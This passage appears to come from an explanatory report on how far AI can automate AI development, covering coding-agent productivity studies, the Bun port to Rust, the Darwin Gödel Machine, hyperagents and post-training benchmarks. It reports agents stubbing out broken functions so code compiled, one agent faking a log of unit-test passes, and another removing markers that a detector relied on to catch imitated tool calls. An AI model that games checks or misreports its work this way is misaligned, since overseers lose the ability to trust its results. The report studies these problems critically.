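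In the second scenario, AI does most of the work of developing AI, while people set the directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000, or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks its evidence points to this scenario.

Only in the third do AI systems build their own successors, as in step 5. The pace would then depend on computing power and on how quickly the systems found more efficient methods. People would mostly oversee and verify what Anthropic calls an expanding "virtual lab". It is least certain about what would happen to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Clark illustrates the danger with a method that is 99.9% accurate in each generation:

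$$0.999^{50} \approx 0.95, \qquad 0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$$

This assumes that no generation of models corrects the errors of earlier ones. Anthropic says that sufficiently capable and well-aligned models might find solutions that people haven't, or might choose to halt development. If they did neither, a laboratory would have good reason to keep people checking each generation even after AI could build the next one without them.

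### What OpenAI and Google say

Some companies are aiming at the third future, or something close to it. Clark quotes OpenAI's goal of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had met this goal by its own measurements. OpenAI wants a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. The start-up Recursive Superintelligence has raised $500 million to automate AI research. Clark argues that so much money should produce at least some progress, which is fair, but investors' confidence doesn't show that step 5 is achievable.

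Google's leaders seemed to disagree in October 2026. Co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on the path of recursive self-improvement (RSI), with researchers and models building the next version together, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026). Pichai told Kantrowitz, in *Sundar Pichai*, that "we are pretty far from the end state of RSI". Later that month he told investors to expect "continued acceleration because of RSI" over the next year, as Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports.

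Most of the disagreement is about terminology. Brin was describing people and models working side by side, and Pichai spoke of agents helping researchers with various parts of development. Both descriptions fit Anthropic's second future, as does that of Koray Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis's successor at DeepMind. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu credits self-improvement for the recent leap in Google's models and intends to keep the process under human oversight. His claim about the leap is harder to reconcile with DeepMind's safety report, which attributed Argon's above-trend results to more investment and computing power.

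### The interests of those who make the case

Anthropic sells Claude, so it stands to benefit if customers and investors believe Claude may soon build its own successor. As a co-founder, Clark does too. Pichai has interests on both sides. Big Technology describes him as a major investor in Anthropic, and he has Google's shareholders to please, but because his company faces possible regulation, he may also want to sound reassuring about how far off the end state is.

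Anthropic, which makes this forecast itself, also says it would be good for the world to be able to slow or pause frontier development, so that society and alignment research can catch up. It expects that it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but argues that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who is in front. This position is weak evidence that Anthropic takes its forecast seriously, though not that the forecast is right. It would be an odd thing to propose if the whole case were a sales pitch, but the commitment requires little of Anthropic until rivals in several countries agree to it.

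## Can AI write and maintain software without engineers?

Software is a large part of the work of building a model, and agents have progressed further with it than with most other parts. If engineers are becoming unnecessary anywhere in AI development, the change should appear in software first.

### How an agent changes a program

Work on shared software usually starts with an issue, a note describing a bug or a missing feature. Suppose someone reports that the export button doesn't work. A coding agent searches the project for the button's code, reads the files around it and runs the program to reproduce the fault. Then it edits the code and runs the tests. If a test fails, the agent uses the error message to try another change. When the tests pass, it submits a pull request, a proposed change for others to review. Someone merges the change into the main version of the program, and a later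 release brings it to users.

People are mostly involved at the start and the end. Someone decides that the export button is worth fixing, and someone reads the pull request, asks for changes and decides whether to merge it. In between, a person may correct the agent or take over. People also wrote the tests beforehand. If no test covers the export button, an agent can break it and every test will still pass.

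Anthropic says its staff still set the goal when they work with Claude, but no longer have to specify the method. For example, an engineer can ask Claude why a network slows down under heavy load without suggesting where to look. Senior staff still decide what a team should build next quarter.

### What the companies count

Anthropic could trace more than 80% of the lines merged into its codebase in May 2026 to Claude. Before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The May figure is probably a bit low, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have also estimated the share at 90% or more, but those estimates include scripts and experimental code.

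These figures, such as Google's of more than 75%, don't show how much of the work AI does without people. Compilers write nearly all machine code, but programmers still have work to do. Lines of code are also a poor measure of work. An engineer may spend a morning finding one wrong line, then get 500 lines of tests from an agent in a few minutes.

AI's share can even rise without people writing any less. Anthropic reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of them, the lines not credited to Claude come to

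$$8 \times (1 - 0.8) = 1.6$$

times an engineer's entire output in 2024. Engineers almost certainly aren't typing more than they used to, given what else is in the remainder. But most of Claude's lines must be additional code, as opposed to code that people would otherwise have written. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality.

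Anthropic's success rate for Claude Code is more relevant to the question because it depends on whether a person had to step in. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. However, another Claude model judges the sessions, and engineers choose which problems to hand over, so a change in their habits can also move the rate. Even if the 76% figure is accurate, about one in four of these sessions fails or needs help. Nobody knows in advance which ones will, so someone who can recognise a failure has to monitor them all.

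### What outside researchers found

Anthropic is not a typical employer of programmers. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million code changes by 170,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Other researchers have tried to measure AI's effect on output, which is more informative than its share of the code.

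The best-known result comes from early 2025, when METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to do 246 tasks on projects they were already working on, as Fortune reported. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to save time, but tasks took 19% longer with it, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Random assignment makes this a strong design, but the result applies to the tools of that spring and is now mostly of historical interest.

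METR (2026) then ran a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR also considers the data unreliable because, as the tools improved, many developers no longer wanted to work without them. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. Since the missing tasks were the ones on which AI helped most, the true speed-up was probably larger than estimated.

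*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a company that was trying hard to benefit from AI. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests they each merged. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

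Some of that increase may have had other causes, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed as a baseline for each month. Their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two alternative methods put the average gain at only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The evidence that AI increased output is stronger than the evidence for how much. The company also gave its engineers unlimited AI budgets, so most other companies should expect smaller gains.

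By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. If AI had done 90% of the work by itself and people had spent all their time on the other 10%, then by the formula Brooks used, output per developer would have risen tenfold. It roughly doubled at most, so people must have been spending a lot of time on changes labelled as AI-authored.

### From code to finished software

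Developers can open more pull requests without finishing more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where much of the world's software is developed. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on a task independently and return a result. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

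| What they counted | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

So developers recorded 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. For a single stage, and giving the two inputs equal weight for simplicity, the model looks like this:

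$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Here $X$ is the work that arrives from the earlier stage, $H$ is human effort and $Y$ is what comes out. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. The researchers estimate it at 0.25, which makes $\rho$ equal to $-3$. Start with $X = H = 1$, so that $Y = 1$, and then let AI produce unlimited code while human effort stays the same. The term $X^{-3}$ shrinks to zero, leaving

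$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{-1/3} \approx 1.26$$

With these weights, an infinite supply of code would raise the output of the next stage by only 26%, because people do part of the work at that stage. That limit would rise if agents also took over testing, reviewing and releasing, but we can't tell from the estimate whether they eventually will.

The researchers also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps across them rose moderately, but the total use of new apps in the apps' first three months didn't increase. Either many of the additional apps weren't very good or users hadn't found them yet, but the data don't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, including the code for training models.

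### The Bun port

The most impressive example of AI-written software in 2026 is probably the translation of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and Claude Code is built on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, which requires programmers to manage much of the memory themselves. Small mistakes in managing memory kept causing Bun to crash or leak memory. The Rust compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs, but a team would have needed about a year to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig.

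In May 2026, Sumner had Claude rewrite Bun in Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in unusual detail, including what went wrong. Sumner is not a neutral observer, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

He ran about 50 workflows, each a loop in which one agent did a piece of work, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at the same time. They first translated all 1,448 Zig files, and none of the resulting code worked. They then worked on the roughly 16,000 errors the compiler reported, and after that on the failing tests. Bun's test suite makes over a million checks and is written in a third language, TypeScript, so it could test the new version exactly as it had tested the old one.

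Sumner wrote little or none of the Rust himself, but he was busy throughout:

- He decided that the port was worth trying, and chose to translate everything at once while keeping the old structure.
- He spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should look in Rust, then read through the resulting guide.
- He had the agents try three files before letting them loose on the other 1,445.
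- Two minutes into the full run, he found agents interfering with one another's unsaved work, and changed the rules about which commands they could use.
- He found that agents were getting code to compile by replacing broken functions with empty stand-ins. He added a rule telling the reviewers to reject elaborate excuses for workarounds.
- For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output, and when something was wrong he had Claude change the workflow that had produced it.
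- Before merging, he checked that the tests were really running, tried the program himself and compared much of the old and new code side by side.

The port passed the whole test suite on all six platforms and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. It is known to have broken 19 things that worked before, all since fixed, and the new version fixes 128 older bugs. Anthropic has shipped it inside Claude Code since June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found a Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code that was newer than the latest official release.

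One engineer using many agents did work that Sumner estimates would have taken three engineers a year. But that engineer had designed the program and had already ported a similar one from another language by hand. Someone who couldn't program might have seen that the code compiled and thought the work was going well, even when the codebase was full of empty functions.

The task also suited agents very well. Anthropic's guide to code migrations says that the old code serves as a specification and that an existing test suite acts as a "built-in referee". In Brooks's terms, the essential difficulty of working out what the program should do had already been resolved, and most of the remaining difficulty was accidental.

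The guide also describes how Mike Krieger, who co-leads the Anthropic Labs team, used agents to turn a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He had no large test suite that would work for both versions, so Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios through each and compared the results. Claude then designed more tests and ran them overnight, four nights in a row, fixing whatever failed. Claude built much of the system for checking its own work, but it could always get the right answer from the old program, which isn't possible when the program is entirely new.

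### Who reads the code

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped largely by using AI for more of the reviews. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

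The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. A reviewer with twice as much to read has a good reason to skim, though a silent approval may still follow a careful reading.

None of this produced an obvious drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-authored changes didn't seem to be followed by unusually many bug fixes. This is reassuring about sudden failures, but much less so about code that slowly becomes harder to understand.

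AI-assisted code may get less review than other code in AI developers' public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. It reports that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and that the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with a trace. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific people may account for it. The rate was below 30% for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people running many agents at once. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person and an AI together in a sample of open-source projects closed with no explicit review.

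How much this matters depends on what automated reviewers catch. In the Bun port, each reviewing agent saw only the proposed change and had instructions to assume it was wrong. One found code that passed a block of memory to another library and freed it before the library had finished using it. The code compiled and looked plausible, and a tired human reviewer could easily have approved it.

The agents were worse at noticing when code that looked the same in Zig and Rust behaved differently, which caused most of the 19 regressions. In one case, a safety check in the Zig version also added a file to a list. The Rust translation was nearly identical, but Rust removes that kind of check from the version that users get, so the file was no longer added. The code still worked in the developers' debugging version, which kept the check.

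Anthropic estimates that automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. Its engineers had missed these bugs, so the result is good evidence that automated review is worth adding to human review. It is weaker evidence that automated review could replace human review, because we would also need to know how many of the bugs that people catch would get past Claude. False alarms matter too, because somebody has to look into them.

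A company can remove the review bottleneck by letting agents approve one another's work, as the company in the study had begun to do for some changes. The risk depends on what the code does. A mistake in the code that scores a model during training could spoil months of work before anyone noticed, whereas one in an internal dashboard would only be a nuisance. Apart from accountability for failures, this is probably the best practical reason for a laboratory to keep people reading at least some of its code.

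### Keeping software working

Agents can already do a good deal of maintenance. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little background. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that caused the crash, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two or three days a person would normally have needed.

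In April 2026, Claude also made more than 800 fixes that together cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought the same work would have taken a person four years, but nobody was going to spend four years on it, so the saving is partly hypothetical. People often use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, and counting the hours "saved" on those jobs exaggerates the benefit. For this reason, a METR (2026) survey asked 349 technical workers how much more *value* they created with AI.

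AI helps less with older code. In the study of the company with the doubling target, starting to use AI raised developers' output by 44% in projects begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. This fits Naur's view that much of the knowledge about a program is in its programmers' heads. But the newer projects also used more modern technology, which may partly explain the difference.

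Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their own, including in how easily another engineer can build on it. But the compiler Naur described took about ten years to decay, and Claude wrote hardly any of Anthropic's code before 2025, so a similar decline would have had little time to appear. One employee describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". An agent could perhaps help such a person work out what they had been doing, but it would have to reconstruct the reasons from the code and any notes people had left.

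It is hard to judge from a growing company's hiring whether AI has reduced its need for engineers. Anthropic can need fewer engineers for each piece of software and still want more of them because it is building more software. It also took on members of Bun's team when it bought Bun. At the company with the doubling target, total pull requests grew about 1.5 times as much as pull requests per developer, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting code. Some of them may have been new hires, and others were probably managers who had returned to programming now that an agent could write the code.

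## Can language models build agentic systems?

An agent's scaffold is ordinary software, so a coding agent can work on one much as it works on any other program. It can even work on its own. This is far easier than building a model, because nobody has to collect trillions of tokens or keep a training run going. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026), which like many papers calls the scaffold a "harness", describes an agent as

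$$h(x; M, T)$$

where $x$ is the task, $M$ the language model, $T$ the tools and $h$ the scaffold's code. The model and tools stay fixed, and only $h$ changes. If an edit makes the agent worse, one can simply throw the edit away.

The choice of scaffold can greatly affect a model's performance. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% of the tasks on a coding benchmark in one scaffold and 53.6% in another. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, so the scaffold may matter less for better models.

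### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. For real software, such proofs are practically impossible. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system, built at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, keeps an archive of coding agents that starts with just one. That first agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, one for running commands and one that could only view or overwrite whole files. Each cycle adds at most one new agent per parent:

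1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as an issue, like the one about the export button.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to a larger set.
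5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of picking an agent in step 1 is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

where $\alpha$ is its score and $n$ is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.1. A childless agent that solves a fifth of them gets about 0.05, so the system picks it half as often but doesn't forget it.

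After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, up from 20%. It had gained a tool for replacing exact pieces of text, and it now made several attempts at each task and used a model to choose the best. According to the survey, Claude Opus 4.5 has since scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, so waiting for a better model would have achieved more than evolving the scaffold did.

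The researchers also ran the system with parts of it removed, on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always continues from the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

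On SWE-bench, 19 of the 30 points gained did not require self-modification in the strict sense, since an agent that never changed could produce them by editing other agents. Letting improved agents do the editing added the other 11. The archive made a bigger difference. Two versions in the best agent's ancestry scored below their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have lost that lineage.

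Some of the gain was specific to the tasks used in the search. The best Polyglot agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used to select it. On the full benchmark, it solved 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. Still, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, which was not used in its evolution.

The evolved scaffolds transferred unevenly to other models. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark from 19.0% to 59.5%. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised Claude's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%, perhaps because it mostly fixed problems that Claude didn't have.

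### Gaming the score

The agents sometimes reported work they hadn't done. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that wrote a fake log showing passes for unit tests it had not run. The agent later read the log and carried on as if its changes had passed. This was probably an error by the model, Claude, rather than an attempt to raise a score, because Claude tended to do it when its input got very long.

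Zhang and colleagues then asked the system to stop its agents from imitating tool calls. They had the scaffold add special markers to the log whenever an agent used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a call. Agent 96 reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications because it had removed the markers, against instructions, so the detector could no longer identify imitated calls.

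Agent 114 may not have been trying to cheat. The scoring code was hidden from it, and a comment in its edit describes a change to a more structured format. But an automated search can go wrong even when no agent is dishonest, because it promotes whatever scores well. On score alone, it would have ranked the agent that broke the detector above the one that made progress. People found the problem by reading the code changes, which is feasible for two modifications but much harder for thousands. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents can build agents, cites several reports of similar behaviour in other systems that improve AI software.

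### Changing the procedure for improvement

People wrote the prompt o1 used to diagnose failed tasks, and the Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't edit it. This worked for coding, where an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at rewriting itself, but it worked badly elsewhere. When the researchers had the system predict which papers a conference would accept, its median test score was 0, and it reached 59% only after people rewrote the prompt for that task.

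Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made the improvement procedure editable too. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which rewrites both agents. The meta agent starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. After 100 cycles, hyperagents reached a median accuracy of 71% on the same prediction task, without a hand-written prompt for the job. An existing human-designed reviewing agent scored 63%.

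The starting score of 0 exaggerates the gain, because the first agent scored 0 only by giving its answers in the wrong format. An agent that accepted nearly every paper was right 49% of the time, which is a fairer baseline. The advantage over the hand-customised system could also be due to chance. Even so, an agent that matches that system without anyone customising it removes a job engineers previously had to do.

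One experiment tested whether the meta agents had learned anything general about improving agents. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and on designing rewards for a simulated robot, and applied them to grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agents and allowed 50 cycles. The original meta agent produced graders with a median accuracy of 0%, while the evolved hyperagents produced graders with 63%. Transferring only the evolved meta agents gave 62%, so nearly all the benefit came from a better procedure for improving agents.

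That procedure included a memory. In one run, the meta agent noted that version 55 reviewed papers too harshly, version 64 was better balanced and version 66 was far too lenient. It used these notes to plan the next change.

The evolved hyperagents seem to have gained an early lead rather than the ability to reach a higher final score. When the researchers let the meta agents keep changing for 200 cycles, the evolved hyperagents reached 64% and a fresh one reached 61%, a difference that chance could explain. Progress in all these experiments levelled off within a few hundred cycles. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't established self-accelerating improvement.

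In another experiment, hyperagents chose which parent agents to build on. They reinvented some well-known search strategies and averaged 0.491 across paper review and robotics, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-written formula. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment gives no evidence that the agents outdid the human design.

### Improving agents that are already good

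Other researchers have divided the work among several agents. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), one agent attempts tasks, a second debugs it, and a third revises the first agent's scaffold, all using GPT-5.4. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) proposes a worker, an evaluator, an agent that evolves the worker's scaffold, and an outer loop that improves the whole arrangement. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent reads the logs and scores of all earlier scaffolds before it proposes a new one.

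A scaffold edit that helps on some tasks can hurt results on others. *Object-Oriented Harness* (2026) reports that the memory added by Agentic Harness Engineering improved results on hard tasks but worsened them on easy ones. The paper's solution is to give each group of similar tasks a separate version of the scaffold.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, explain why this problem gets worse as agents get better. Let $p_0$ be the share of tasks that the agent already solves, $r$ the share of its failures that a change rescues, and $q$ the share of its successes that the change breaks. The gain is

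$$\Delta = (1 - p_0)\,r - p_0\,q$$

Suppose a change to an agent makes it solve half of the tasks it previously failed, but fail a fifth of the tasks it previously solved. An agent that solved 20% of its tasks, like the first Darwin Gödel Machine agent, would gain 36 percentage points, while one that solved 73.2% would lose about 1.

One system compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and writes a rule for when to intervene and what to check. For example, one draft rule required the agent to run the existing tests and fix any failures. The revised rule required it to fix only the failures its own change had caused and to report the others. The system then discards rules that would trigger almost everywhere or that depend on the solution to one task.

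The researchers evolved the scaffolds on 100 tasks, froze them, and tested them on two other benchmarks. This table compares methods on one of them, DeepSWE, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the same starting scaffold. The last two columns show how many points each method gained from rescued tasks and lost from broken ones.

| Scaffold | Score | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 73.2% | | |
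| Meta-Harness | 69.0% | 12.7 | 16.8 |
| Self-Harness | 73.5% | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| TransHarness | 76.4% | 13.0 | 9.7 |

All three methods rescued about the same number of tasks, but TransHarness broke fewer. The comparison comes from the TransHarness paper, so someone else should repeat it before anyone dismisses the other methods. TransHarness's gain of 3.2 points is also fewer than four of the 113 tasks. Its results across 12 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are more convincing, since it improved all of them, by between 1.1 and 7.9 points. But each combination had its own newly evolved scaffold, so this is evidence that gains carry over to new tasks, not that they carry over to new models.

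Xia and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek with their scaffold beat GPT-6 Astra, which scored 74.0% on DeepSWE. However, Astra ran in a standard scaffold, and DeepSeek was less than one percentage point behind Astra before they changed anything.

### What people fixed in advance

| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | TransHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for Polyglot tests and o1 for diagnosis | Commercial models, frozen | Three models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
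| Tasks | SWE-bench and Polyglot | Coding, paper review, robot rewards, mathematics grading | 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro |
| Scorer | The benchmarks' tests | Tests, human decisions and grades, a physics simulation | The benchmark's tests |
| Budget | 80 cycles, about $22,000 for SWE-bench | 50 to 200 cycles, with a time limit on each | Three attempts at each task |
| Improvement procedure | Diagnosis prompt and choice of parents | Choice of parents, except in one experiment | How to write, check and select rules |

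People also chose how to measure success in the other systems. *Meta-Harness* evaluates each proposed scaffold on tasks supplied to it, and Agentic Harness Engineering used the 89 tasks of an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.

These systems develop their methods without human direction. Nobody told the Darwin Gödel Machine to replace text by exact match, or told a hyperagent to keep notes. People partly direct the next step, since a hyperagent chooses what to change, but a formula written by people usually determines which version it changes. People also set the goal, the measure of success and the resources.

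The hyperagent researchers withheld the scorer partly to stop agents from gaming it. Their experiments therefore don't show whether an agent would choose good measures if it were free to, although agent 114 is a reason for caution. They also provide little evidence about whether agents can work out what somebody wants, which Brooks considered the hard part of software. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for this, because they start with a complete specification and unlimited access to the scorer. In its test, an agent has to build another agent by piecing together the requirements from evidence and questioning a stakeholder. That is closer to what an engineer does for a client, but the client still decides what the agent is for.

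## Can language models train new language models?

Editing a scaffold doesn't change the model's parameters. To change them, an agent has to run a training job, which can take hours or weeks and may produce a useless model. Researchers have tested agents on parts of this work, starting with the training code.

### Faster training code

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives that model some code that trains a small AI model. The new model must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Anthropic reports that the average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

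The company warns that the speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code is. If that code had been ten times faster, the same finished program would have scored about 5 instead of 52. Comparing the models with each other is more informative, because they all started from the same code. The comparison with people is less exact, because a person can reach a fourfold speedup in a working day, but a specialist with a month might get much further.

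Faster code also trains the same model for less money, but finding a better way for a model to learn is a different kind of improvement. Karpathy's agent could look for both, using a method he calls autoresearch. The agent edits a short training script, trains a small language model on one processor and checks a single score. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that each experiment gets five minutes. Because the limit is on time, a change can help either by speeding up the arithmetic or by helping the model learn more from each token.

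Only about one in 35 of the agent's experiments led to an improvement. That rate is fine when a failed experiment takes five minutes, but it would be terrible if each one tied up a cluster for a week.

### Building smaller models

MLE-bench tests a larger share of the work. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a given dataset. The agent gets the data, a description of the task and the scoring metric, and must produce a working model. It earns a medal if its entry would have beaten a set percentage of the human competitors.

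*AIBuildAI* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a manager agent oversees several attempts at once. For each attempt, it can call on a designer to plan the model, a coder to write and debug the program, or a tuner to run the training and adjust the settings. In one competition, the task was to restore a word deleted from a sentence without knowing where it had been. The designer proposed seven approaches. The manager had four built and tested, then sent one back for a change to how it hid words, and this version won. The winning version tries a blank at every position in the sentence, uses BERT, an older language model, to fill it, and picks the position where BERT is most confident.

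The system won medals in 63.1% of the competitions, which put it first on the MLE-bench leaderboard on 18 March 2026. Its medal rate was 77% on the 22 easiest competitions and 47% on the 15 hardest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it matches highly experienced AI engineers.

That may be too generous. Kaggle competitors often publish their methods after a competition ends, and the designer can search the web, so some of the medals may reflect skill at finding and adapting a known solution. Human engineers often do this too, but it is weaker evidence that the system could solve a problem nobody had solved before. The solution to the missing-word task also depends on BERT, which somebody else had already pretrained.

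### Post-training a small language model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could take over a whole stage of building a language model. Each run pairs one of four base models with one of seven benchmarks. The base models have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and have finished pretraining, but they can't yet follow instructions well. The agent gets the model, the program that scores it, internet access and one Nvidia H100 processor for 10 hours. It has to find its own data and write its own training code. It may not train on the test questions, tamper with the scoring or submit a different model.

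One run shows what this involves. Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to complete Python functions:

1. It checked how much time it had and tested the base model, which got none of 20 problems right.
2. It searched the web for coding exercises and wrote a training script, including a filter to remove exercises that resembled the test.
3. It started training on about 203,000 examples. After almost six hours the job hit a time limit, 38% of the way through.
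4. It cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a run. The scoring program then crashed because a configuration file was missing, so the agent found and downloaded the file. The model now scored 28.7%.
5. With 48 minutes left, it trained again on 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%.

The whole attempt cost $4.62 in Claude usage fees. An experienced engineer would probably have stopped the first training job within minutes, since the progress bar still showed nine hours remaining when the job failed. But the agent recovered without help and finished with a much better model than it had been given.

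To combine the benchmarks, the researchers gave each one a weight:

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

Here $s_i^{\text{base}}$ is the base model's score on benchmark $i$, and $s_i^{\text{official}}$ is the score of the version that the model's developer post-trained and released. A benchmark therefore counts for more when the developer's post-training raises the score less. For example, one point on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, counts about three times as much as one point on BFCL, which tests whether a model can write a correct request to a software tool.

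The best agent in March 2026 was Claude Opus 4.6, with an average of 23.2%. The table compares the models it trained with the official versions and with the untrained base models, which the researchers tested with and without a few worked examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
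| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| BFCL (software tools) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
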